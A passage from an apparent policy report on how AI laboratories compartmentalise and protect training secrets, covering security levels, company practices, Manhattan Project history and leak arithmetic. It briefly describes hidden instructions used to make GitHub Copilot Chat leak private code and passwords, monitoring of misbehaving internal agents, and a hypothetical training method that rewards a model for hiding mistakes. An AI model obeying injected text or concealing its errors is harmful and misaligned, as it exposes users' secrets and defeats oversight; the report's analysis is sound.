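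The benefit shrinks when people have to work across compartments. If each researcher needs two of the four secrets, 50 people know each one, and its chance of leaking rises to 39%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that researchers leak independently, but the example shows why a laboratory has to choose its boundaries carefully. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several, such as separating the design of new models from the processing of training data, or current capabilities from future research plans.

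Compartments work best for a secret with many parts, such as a training pipeline. A laboratory can't usefully divide an insight that fits in one sentence, so it can only reduce the number of people who hear it.

### Levels one and two: basic hygiene

Level one should stop amateurs. Most of its measures, such as encrypted disks and two-factor authentication, come from the 2024 list for protecting model weights. The new ones include keeping internal test models off the public internet, installing software that detects intrusions, and asking staff to sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic insights. Researchers would barely notice these measures. However, anyone logged in can still read any team's work, so a thief needs only one employee's account.

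Level two should stop a professional hacker who spends a few weeks looking for an easy target. The laboratory manages phones and laptops centrally, gives people access according to their role, and bans staff from sharing sensitive insights by text message or personal email. It trains staff to expect attempts to steal secrets. When people leave, it promptly removes their access, recovers their devices, and reminds them of their duties.

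The main change to the working day is an informal rule that managers share sensitive results only with the teams that need them. A researcher from another team has to ask and give a reason. No software enforces the rule, so a manager who likes to be helpful can easily undermine it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already have the measures in both levels.

### Level three: formal compartments

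At level three, where the adversaries are criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders, the laboratory now writes down what each compartment contains and who may access it. Each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and its members sign a separate confidentiality agreement. The login system gives access only to listed members.

A laboratory can label documents by sensitivity, and software can use the labels to block actions such as saving a file to an outside cloud account. Other software can record what passes between compartments and flag unusual patterns, such as one person collecting material from several compartments.

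Security measures affect researchers' daily work. Researchers can use only company devices for sensitive work, can't plug in a USB drive, and may be unable to take a screenshot or paste text into another program. They lock away their notes and clear the whiteboard before leaving. Security staff randomly check desks and devices, and sometimes take a laptop apart to look for hidden hardware. Engineers who need special access to a system get it for one task, after which it expires.

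The laboratory also screens recruits for sensitive roles and sets up an insider threat programme that includes behavioural monitoring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider these measures a noticeable burden, but say that security-conscious companies in defence and other regulated industries already carry it.

### Level four: two people and a locked room

Level four should stop the routine operations of leading state-backed groups. Such a group might place an agent on the staff, so the laboratory assumes any single employee could be working for someone else. Nobody can access the most sensitive insights alone. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls one compartment's servers can't read another's files.

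The systems that run the most sensitive work are not connected to the internet. Researchers leave their phones outside certain rooms, work without Wi-Fi and may have their bags searched on the way out. They discuss extremely sensitive insights only in soundproof rooms.

The laboratory can also set a "canary trap" by giving people slightly different versions of the same document. Suppose a training recipe has ten details that each have two equally good settings. This allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to give every employee of a fairly large company a unique copy. If one version appears at a competitor, the laboratory knows whose copy it was. The trap works less well against someone who explains the recipe from memory, because they may leave out the details that identify them.

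Several of the new rules affect life outside the office:

- Staff need approval for travel abroad, especially to places where a foreign service might approach them.
- People with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion.
- The laboratory reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work.
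- Remote work is possible only from a few approved, fixed locations, which rules out cafés and hotel rooms.

People in powerful technical roles must also take holidays. While they are away, somebody else does their job and may notice if they have misused their access. A separate surveillance programme combines records of building entry, travel, meetings and communications to look for unusual behaviour.

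### Level five: cleared staff on a closed site

Level five is meant to defend against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first four levels are likely to stop the adversaries they are designed for, but say only that a level-five system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these top-priority operations.

Researchers may discuss the protected insights only inside approved secure areas, even with trusted colleagues. Only people who hold a security clearance or have passed an equivalent check can work on certain insights. The laboratory would not routinely share those insights with foreign nationals, which could exclude many of its own researchers. Staff can no longer work remotely, face tighter travel restrictions, and may have to live on or next to the site.

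At the most sensitive level, each person belongs to only one compartment or a group of closely related ones, and may have to wait before moving to another. Files pass between compartments on physical media, with two people present. Building the facilities and getting security clearances for staff can take years and may require government help, so a laboratory can't adopt this level quickly after a threat appears.

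### One training recipe at three levels

Dr. Chen, a researcher at the invented company whose training recipe ended up in a chat channel, had a good reason to ask about the recipe. Her team was choosing training data and needed to know how the recipe's efficiency depended on the data mix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace her request through each security level, and the table covers levels two, three and four.

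| | Level two | Level three | Level four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the team that owns the recipe, after Chen's manager asks | The owner of the recipe's compartment | Two authorised people from that compartment |
| What Chen learns | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | A similar summary, written to exclude the recipe's techniques and settings | The same kind of summary, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
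| What a thief gets from her account | Her team's files and the summary | Much the same, but repeated requests to other compartments may raise an alarm | Much the same, and even control of all her team's servers would not reveal the recipe |
| What record remains | Perhaps only some messages | A log of the transfer | A log, a marked copy, and tags on documents she bases on it |

Chen can do her work at each of these levels without seeing the full recipe. Most of the improvement between levels two and four comes from making the boundary harder to break and leaks easier to trace.

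The example is an easy case for compartmentalisation because Chen knows exactly what to ask and a short summary is enough to answer the question. Researchers often don't know what they need until they see it. The summary can also leak information. If a good researcher learns from it that efficiency collapses without one unusual kind of data, they may be able to guess much of the recipe.

The people with access to the recipe's compartment still know the whole recipe, and even at level four they could describe it to a housemate without leaving a log entry or a marked copy.

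### Rules for systems and rules for people

Even at the higher levels, most measures concern computers, documents and buildings. Of the 39 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at level four, only seven come under personnel security. At level five, four out of ten do. But a rule about where employees may travel or live can affect them much more than a dozen changes to encryption.

Apart from training and confidentiality agreements, the first three levels barely restrict researchers' social lives. A researcher at a level-three laboratory could live with a competitor's employee without telling anyone. At level four, a researcher with the most sensitive access would probably have to report the arrangement. The reporting requirement isn't a ban, and the laboratory might only remind the researcher what not to discuss at home.

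This order fits the threat of leaks between friends rather badly, because most of the rules that affect private contact begin at level four, yet such leaks don't require a state-backed adversary. A laboratory that stops at level three has to rely on its staff's discretion and on having told few people the secret. The levels are benchmarks that needn't be followed item by item, so it could adopt a milder form of relationship reporting sooner, where employment law allows.

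Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars external reviewers of the company's risk reports from living with Anthropic staff or having family or romantic relationships with them. The rule is meant to keep the reviews independent, so it doesn't show that Anthropic regards shared houses as a danger to its secrets.

### Where the experts agreed

RAND's experts largely agreed on levels one and two. They also agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartmentalisation, and that laboratories should invest in personnel measures such as handling departures carefully.

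Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against stray electronic signals were necessary or worth the money, but those from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential against attacks by states. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it knew best.

The measures that would slow research and change a company's culture were highly controversial. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be very disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular laboratory's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

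The levels are also based on expert judgement rather than trials. Nobody has compared similar laboratories at levels two and three to see which loses fewer secrets. The agreement on basic measures is reassuring, since they are cheap and other industries have long used them. AI laboratories have much less experience of operating at level four or five.

### Anthropic's safeguards and the insiders they cover

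Anthropic announced plans in October 2024 that resemble level three. It still publishes them, described as non-binding, on the page that records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The plans would give staff different levels of clearance, classify data and separate different kinds of asset into compartments. They explicitly cover training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for a training run. Anthropic also planned regular sweeps for listening devices, and fake model weights to lure intruders. It wrote that many of the measures were already in place but did not specify which.

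The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 focus on model weights. In a report, Anthropic describes their security side as defending weights against non-state attackers, and admits that the first version will almost certainly have flaws. In its announcement, the company mentions more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on the flow of outgoing data.

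Just before this, on May 14, the company had narrowed the range of insiders that the standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change, it excluded anyone working for a state and all sophisticated insiders. The policy classed people as sophisticated if they had access to the systems that process weights or could request it temporarily.

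Anthropic still places controls on that colleague, such as requiring a second person's approval, but it didn't promise that they would be enough. The distinction is also of little use for protecting ideas, because a researcher who remembers every important training technique but can't access the weights would count as a basic insider.

The July 2026 version of the policy has a more ambitious goal for AI systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic recommends that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require compartments, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

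However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that RAND's level four for weights has become an industry-wide recommendation too, although Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. Both recommendations aim to prevent catastrophes, and a laboratory could achieve that and still lose a valuable training recipe to a competitor.

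Anthropic has begun to test some of the stricter measures. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reports that by October it had built prototype environments, partly to learn how much productivity it would lose by cutting its main research systems off from the internet. It did little work on the physical security that an isolated site would also need. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

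Anthropic shares the complete roadmap with all full-time employees, and its policy requires it to give unredacted risk reports to at least 200 people. Other staff with "regular clearance" receive versions with few redactions, which suggests that some employees have a higher clearance. In February 2026, Anthropic let its technical employees in general read passages that it had removed from a public report on sabotage by AI because they could help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive. Employees can challenge a company's account of its risks only if they know what it has left out, but sharing this material also increases the number of people who could leak it.

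### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has used a form of compartmentalisation that its staff call "information tenting", the Financial Times reported in July 2025. While the company was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and used fingerprint scanners to control access to certain rooms.

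This is the clearest example of a leading laboratory restricting conversation about a research idea, and it resembles level three. The account comes from people who spoke to a newspaper, though, and doesn't show how strictly OpenAI enforced the rule. Competitors followed o1 quickly, but they may not have needed a leak to do so, so their speed doesn't mean that the restriction failed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels for model weights. The September 2025 version recommends level three for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and level four for models that could fully automate it. Outsiders can tell from these levels how capable an attacker the company hopes to withstand, but not which employees can read about which projects. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had separately tightened its review of papers and introduced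 a six-month delay before publishing strategically important work on generative AI. RAND lists publication review at level four, so a laboratory may adopt one measure from a high level long before it meets the whole level.

### Policy and practice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies' statements about themselves or press reports citing unnamed employees. Anthropic promises an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether those procedures work. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of their defences from attackers, so outsiders may never be able to verify everything.

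Companies' reports of their own failures are useful evidence because companies rarely have a reason to invent them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable, and used the models for things outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026.

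Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data, but the company's own controls had neither prevented nor detected the misuse. The incident involved use of a model rather than theft of an insight, so it is only indirect evidence about compartments. It does show that people on the edge of an organisation can get more access than its policy intends.

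### When the AI assistant has more access than its user

Compartments are designed on the assumption that people get information from files or from each other. Many researchers now also get it from an internal AI assistant, which may have access to far more of the company's code than they do. Suppose Dr. Chen asks the assistant to speed up a program that loads training data, and it suggests a solution copied from the recipe team's private code. She has learned part of the recipe without opening a forbidden file, and she may not realise where the suggestion came from.

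Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about leaks through AI assistants, which can happen by accident or be caused deliberately by an attacker with access to the assistant. In 2025 researchers showed they could extract source code and passwords from private projects by hiding instructions in text that GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, would read. None of the report's examples involves an AI laboratory losing a training secret this way, so the danger is plausible but its frequency is unknown.

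The right defence depends on how the assistant gets its information. If it searches the company's files each time someone asks a question, the laboratory can limit the search to files the user is allowed to open. Chen's assistant would then never find the recipe team's code. This works only if the permissions are correct, and at level two they may depend on little more than habit.

The problem is harder if the laboratory has trained the assistant on its private code. The information is then spread through the model's weights, with no label showing which compartment it came from. A filter might block some answers, but a user could ask for the same idea in different words. It is safer to keep the most sensitive material out of the training data or to train a separate assistant for each compartment, though this would make each assistant less useful.

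RAND's level two requires a laboratory to review any use of highly sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary. This would prevent leaks between teams only if the laboratory treated every compartment as a separate boundary. At level four, developers working on sensitive insights may not use outside cloud assistants. That stops code from reaching another company, but an internal assistant could still expose one team's code to another.

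Security teams' own AI tools, such as the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI uses to trace leaks, need even broader access. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems. Such a system would help catch an insider who collects material from several compartments. It would also bring together much of the information the compartments are meant to separate, so the laboratory would have to restrict and monitor the system's operators especially carefully.

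Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is more developed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company extended this monitoring in August 2026 to most internal use of its most advanced agents. The main purpose is to catch agents that misbehave, but a laboratory could use similar records to discover that an assistant had shown someone a file from the wrong compartment. If the laboratory keeps the assistant's answers, it can find out later who saw the secret and when, which is harder to do when a colleague reveals it in conversation.

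## What does restricting access cost research and safety?

A laboratory that tells a secret to 50 people is less likely to leak it than one that tells 500, but the other 450 have to work without it. Some will repeat experiments that have already failed, and some may miss a danger they would otherwise have recognised. These harms are hard to measure because nobody can count the ideas researchers would have had with better information. Most of the evidence on them is old or comes from outside AI.

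### How many people should know?

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance that one person keeps it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n people keep it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for p = 0.5%, which is an invented figure.

| People who know | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance of a leak within three months | Added to the yearly chance by one more person |
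|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 0.48 points |
| 50 | 22% | 6% | 0.39 points |
| 150 | 53% | 17% | 0.24 points |
| 500 | 92% | 47% | 0.04 points |

Widening access from 50 people to 500 raises the yearly chance of a leak by about 70 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the yearly benefit exceeds about 70% of the cost of a leak. If a leak would cost $50 million, the extra 450 people have to produce about $35 million of additional value a year, or about $77,000 each.

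The 51st person to learn a secret adds nearly ten times as much risk of a leak as the 501st, because once 500 people know it, somebody will probably leak it anyway. A laboratory should therefore be strictest about the first few dozen people it tells. If it tells 200 people and makes everyone else ask for access, it already runs a 63% risk of a leak and still has much of the inconvenience of secrecy.

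Nobody knows the value of p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret, and the benefit of restricting access depends heavily on it. If p is 0.05%, expanding access from 50 people to 500 raises the risk of a leak by only 20 percentage points. If p is 5%, it raises the risk by only 8 points, because a group of 50 would almost certainly leak the secret anyway. Limiting access to 50 people reduces the risk most when p is between these two values.

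The formula also assumes that people leak independently, although colleagues influence each other. In an extreme case, suppose the 500 people belong to ten teams, and in any year the members of a team either all leak or all keep quiet. Each person's risk is still 0.5%, but there are only ten separate chances of a leak, so the total risk falls from 92% to 5%. Real teams are somewhere in between. But people may guard a secret less carefully when they think everyone knows it, so p could rise as access widens.

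The calculation also omits the value of a head start. If a technique gives a laboratory only a three-month lead, a leak in the fourth month does the laboratory no harm. Over three months, widening access from 50 people to 500 raises the risk of a leak by 41 percentage points instead of 70, and a leak halfway through loses only half of the lead.

A sensible laboratory first tells the people who need a secret most, so the 400th person told probably benefits much less than the 40th.

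### Delay at HP Labs

*Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) examines how HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard, protected its information. The researchers interviewed five staff at one site, from a research engineer to the laboratory's director, for about an hour and a half each. The staff complained more often about delay than about worse decisions or less creativity, which the researchers had expected to hear about.

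In one software project, HP Labs put identifying tags in each copy of the source code to trace any leaked copy to the person who had received it. Several staff members considered this effective, but it delayed distribution of the code and made the project take longer. In another case, a partner's country required encrypted messages, while HP Labs normally sent plain text so that it could audit what people shared. Reconciling the two rules caused delays and extra work.

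Secrecy can cause delays, which are a serious problem because companies protect their inventions partly by being first. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial research laboratories, which the HP researchers cite, most manufacturing industries relied more on secrecy and speed than on patents.

Suppose that a technique gives a laboratory a three-month lead over its rivals and that a leak destroys the whole lead. With the three-month risks from the table, the expected lead is:

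500 people know: 3 × 0.53 ≈ 1.6 months

50 people know, no delay: 3 × 0.94 ≈ 2.8 months

50 people know, one month's delay: 2 × 0.94 ≈ 1.9 months

50 people know, two months' delay: 1 × 0.94 ≈ 0.9 months

Restricting access stops being worthwhile once it delays the work by about 1.3 months. In a project that would otherwise take ten months, that is a slowdown of 13%.

The researchers acknowledge that five interviews at one laboratory can't show how large such delays usually are. The staff may also have mentioned delay most because it is easier to notice than the ideas they missed by never seeing a file.

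HP Labs also faced a different threat from the one AI laboratories face. Its staff worried most about their clients' confidential information and did not expect other leading technology companies to spy on them. The director said the laboratory had chosen to be open internally because the benefits outweighed the risk. A company whose rivals would pay heavily for its training methods could reasonably choose to restrict internal access.

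### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, compartmentalised information on a huge scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work between distant sites and, according to the Nuclear Museum, was the only person who knew about the entire project. Most workers learned only what their jobs required, and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors.

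Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. The US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had set by June 1943. Anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but urged people to think before they spoke. He also held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes Oppenheimer's policy as an attempt to find a middle ground between Groves's compartments and the complete openness that most of the scientists wanted.

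Oppenheimer accepted that free discussion inside the laboratory required tight controls on contact with the outside. Military police guarded the gates. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail, and security staff monitored some long-distance calls. Until autumn 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies.

Restrictions on sharing information between the sites still caused trouble. Groves forbade discussion at Los Alamos of production schedules and engineering details at other sites, although the laboratory badly needed to know when it would receive its material. In May 1943 a review committee noted that Los Alamos had learned somewhat by accident of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, and recommended more systematic contact with the rest of the project.

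### The hazard at Oak Ridge

The best-known example of compartmentalisation creating danger comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that most workers there did not know what the uranium was for. When they kept failing to measure its enrichment correctly, his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting the plant. The army objected because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

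Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. Doing so could have caused a criticality accident, in which enough uranium comes together to start a chain reaction and release deadly radiation.

The army had considered this risk and dismissed it, because a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and the plant would never hold that much at once. But it did not know that neutrons, the particles that drive the reaction, are far more effective when water slows them. By Feynman's account, a hundredth of that amount could be enough to start a reaction in water.

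At Oak Ridge, Feynman found boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules reliably without understanding them, and the colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain the physics. The engineers then formed groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

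Feynman told this story years later, to entertain, but *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, from the local tourism site Explore Oak Ridge, partly supports his account. It describes drums of enriched uranium solution, holding 300 to 3,000 gallons, in potentially unsafe arrangements at one of the plants.

Secrecy was only part of the cause. In a history that Schlesser (1992) reprints in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Hugh Paxton explains that designers had no guidance on criticality because nobody could do the necessary experiments until enriched uranium and plutonium became available. Knowledge did not guarantee safety either. Los Alamos scientists understood the danger better than anyone, but they did criticality experiments by hand until a second fatal accident, which killed the physicist Louis Slotin. Still, secrecy at Oak Ridge did keep existing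 knowledge from the people handling the uranium.

### Speed and spies at Los Alamos

Feynman also describes how secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. The army had recruited young men with engineering ability to run calculating machines there, but told them nothing about what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project, the recruits completed nine problems in three months, or nine times as many per month. Feynman recalls that they began working at night without supervision and invented better methods.

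The lecture probably explains only part of this improvement. Feynman had recently replaced a manager who was neglecting the group to play with the machines, and the group had spent part of the early months getting new equipment to work. It had also learned to run two or three problems at once. Still, understanding the problem very likely helped people find a better way to solve it.

The openness that helped honest scientists also helped spies. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, did the same without knowing about Fuchs. According to the Department of Energy, Hall's information confirmed Fuchs's and was an important supplement to it. A second leak can therefore be valuable even after the first has given away much of the secret, a possibility the simple formula ignores.

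Stricter compartments might have reduced what the two men could pass on, but each would still have known about his own work. Nobody can say how much the added restrictions would have delayed the bomb. The project succeeded quickly despite the compartments it had, perhaps partly because its most difficult design work took place in the one laboratory with an open colloquium.

Excluding people didn't always protect secrets either. In February 1942 the US Navy refused a security clearance to the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed petitions it considered radical. Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw the uranium research, overruled the Navy. As Wellerstein recounts, Bush thought scientists of doubtful loyalty might be less of a risk inside the project, where they would be under oath and observation, than outside it, where the press was already speculating about uranium. Three years later,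 visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the project's plant in Tennessee. Security officers suspected a leak, but the visitors said they had worked out the plant's purpose themselves.

An AI laboratory could hold a colloquium like Oppenheimer's much more easily than it could isolate its staff as Los Alamos did. Its researchers live in shared houses and have friends at rival companies. If everyone at the laboratory hears about every project, each researcher could pass more secrets to those friends. Los Alamos therefore supports the claim that open discussion helps difficult research more strongly than the claim that such discussion is safe when staff live normal lives.

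### What happened to secret patents

Wartime patent secrecy is closer to an experiment. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 applications, about one in 25, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Applicants received no patent, could not appeal, and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

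Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how this secrecy affected later inventions. He left out Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret. He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as similar patents, which would have made secrecy look good for them.

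Gross instead used the fact that most orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years but one filed in 1945 for only months. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, and checked how the difference changed with the filing year. As a hypothetical example, secret patents might be 8 percentage points more likely than ordinary ones to be cited if filed in 1945, but 2 points less likely if filed in 1940. The longer secrecy would then have reduced the chance of a citation by 10 points, provided officials applied the same standards throughout. Gross found little sign that the standards had changed.

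The results differed between two groups:

- Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940.
- Among contractors to the government's wartime research office, the length of secrecy made no detectable difference.

Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and this may have protected them from some of the harm of secrecy. If so, a laboratory might reduce that harm by making exceptions easy to request.

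The damage to later research was mostly temporary. Patents kept secret for less time were cited more by inventions filed three or four years later, but this advantage then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, but that the original ideas were not permanently forgotten.

Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting out of the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About one in ten terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

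Secrecy also achieved its purpose. New technical words from the titles of secret patents remained rare in other patents and in books until 1945, then quickly became more common.

These findings apply only partly to AI laboratories. The secrecy orders also took away patent rights and often prevented sales, so firms may have left a field because they could no longer make money in it. A laboratory that keeps its own method secret, by contrast, can still use it. The drop in follow-on inventions is more relevant, because it suggests what can happen when other researchers can't see a result they would have built on.

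### Dangers that no single team can see

Dividing knowledge between teams can hide a danger from both. At Oak Ridge, one group knew how the workers were handling uranium and another knew how water affects neutrons. The same could happen at an AI laboratory. One team might find that a new training method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, while another plans to use that method on a model that will review the company's code. Neither team would have reason to worry unless it learned what the other was doing.

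The leak formula also works for noticing danger. Suppose that anyone who knows both facts has a 2% chance of seeing the problem. If 100 people know both:

Chance that somebody notices = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If compartments leave only five people who know both, the chance falls to about 10%.

A defender of compartments can reply that the laboratory should give a small safety team access to everything. If 20 people who look for such problems full-time each have a 10% chance of noticing this one, the chance that at least one of them does is 88%. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of the 20 leaks is about 10%, compared with 39% for 100 people. On these invented numbers, a dedicated team is as likely to find the danger as a staff with general access, and much less likely to leak the secret.

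Giving a safety team access to every compartment is a good solution if the team has enough people and knows where to look. Oak Ridge was dangerous partly because the army thought it had already dealt with the risk. Experts from outside a project may also miss practical details that seem too ordinary to report, such as how workers move a container. A thief who recruits a member of the team also gains access to every compartment.

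Informal warnings can fill some of the gaps. One engineer at HP Labs said he would break the rules to prevent a serious mistake, beginning with words such as "I am telling you something I really shouldn't tell you". A laboratory that strictly enforces its compartments may discourage such warnings, so it needs an approved way to pass urgent concerns between teams and protection for staff who take a concern outside the company.

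### Safety research that rivals don't see

The same engineer said there was some information he could never reveal to outsiders, however badly his silence affected them. If AI companies keep similar secrets from each other, one laboratory could discover a hazard by making a mistake, and the others could then make the same mistake.

In principle, a laboratory has little reason to hide a pure safety finding. As von Hippel observed of chemical companies and dioxin, a firm may gain no advantage from keeping a hazard secret. But safety findings often contain valuable information about capabilities. A laboratory that warns its rivals about a side effect of a new training method also reveals that it uses the method and probably that the method works. It could publish the warning without the details of the method, but other researchers then couldn't repeat the experiment or test a remedy.

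General publication rules can have the same effect. Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay for strategically important papers could hold back a safety result that appears in the same paper as a useful technique. Nobody appears to have measured how much safety research AI companies withhold for such reasons, and outsiders can't count the papers that companies decide not to write.

### What outside evaluators can publish

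A company can let an independent evaluator see its secrets and then publish conclusions without revealing the details. Anthropic has done this several times with the evaluation organisation METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it also commented on what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version.

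METR has had less say over evidence that Anthropic never put in a report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey about model use. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR, but METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave it out of the report.

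Access to details allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it. METR has since published its own assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

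People who read METR's reviews still can't check the unpublished evidence. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because it knew how the company had conducted it, but if METR has misread an internal measurement, an outside statistician has little chance of finding the error. Governments deciding whether AI research is accelerating dangerously have to trust METR's judgement, and so do rival companies.

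This is still much better than having only the company's word. A company may have a good reason to withhold evidence, since details of what speeds up its research could show competitors how to do the same. But it might also withhold evidence to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. It would help if evaluators always said whether they agreed with what the company left out.

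### Why leaks can also make AI less safe

People who favour tight restrictions make the strong counterargument that leaked capabilities are dangerous too. A rival or a foreign state that obtains a powerful training method may use it with fewer safeguards. A leak can also reduce the time a careful laboratory has for testing. With a three-month lead, it can spend two months testing a model and still release it first. If a leak cuts the lead to one month, the same tests would let a rival release first.

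The physicist Niels Bohr believed that secrecy about the atomic bomb would increase the danger in the long run. He argued in a July 1944 memorandum that continued secrecy was a fallacy, and later said that only a free exchange of information could prevent a nuclear arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither, as Wellerstein notes, so nobody knows whether openness would have worked. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb through spies, which gave it the technical information without the trust Bohr hoped to build.

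The argument about lead time also depends on how a laboratory uses its lead. If it uses the three months to train a still more powerful model, keeping the secret has not added any time for safety work. Secrecy about safeguards can do harm as well, because rivals will probably build similar models eventually and will need to make them safe.

Suppose that five laboratories each have a 4% chance of causing a serious accident, and that one of them discovers a safeguard that cuts its own chance to 1%:

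Only one laboratory uses the safeguard: 1 − 0.99 × 0.96⁴ ≈ 16% chance of an accident

All five use it: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% chance of an accident

Now suppose that publishing the safeguard also reveals a way to make models more capable, and this raises the other four laboratories' risk. If their risk ends up at 3% each, the total is about 12%, and publication still helps. At 5% each, the total is about 19%, and everyone would have been safer if the laboratory had not published.

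## Where does the law allow, require or forbid control over staff?

The law on restricting staff varies sharply by place. A company in London can pay a departing researcher to stay at home for months before joining a rival, while one in San Francisco usually can't delay the move but can sue if the researcher takes its secrets. American law also limits how far companies can silence staff, treat them differently because of where they come from, or make agreements about them with competitors.

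### What an engineer may take to a new job

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it is valuable because competitors don't generally know it and couldn't readily discover it by proper means. The owner can sue someone who acquires the secret improperly, or who discloses or uses it without permission. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful. An engineer's general skill is not a trade secret, even if the employer paid for its development.

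A single training technique can involve both secrets and skill. In an invented example, Priya trains reasoning models with a published method that scores each answer by comparing its reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Priya's team discovers that training works best on problems the model solves 30 to 60% of the time, provided the team remeasures this rate every 200 steps. Using these settings reduces the computing power needed by a quarter. Priya then leaves for a competitor.

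| What Priya knows | May she use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the model always or never solves are useless for training | Yes | It follows from the published formula, and researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University described a way to discard such problems in 2025 |
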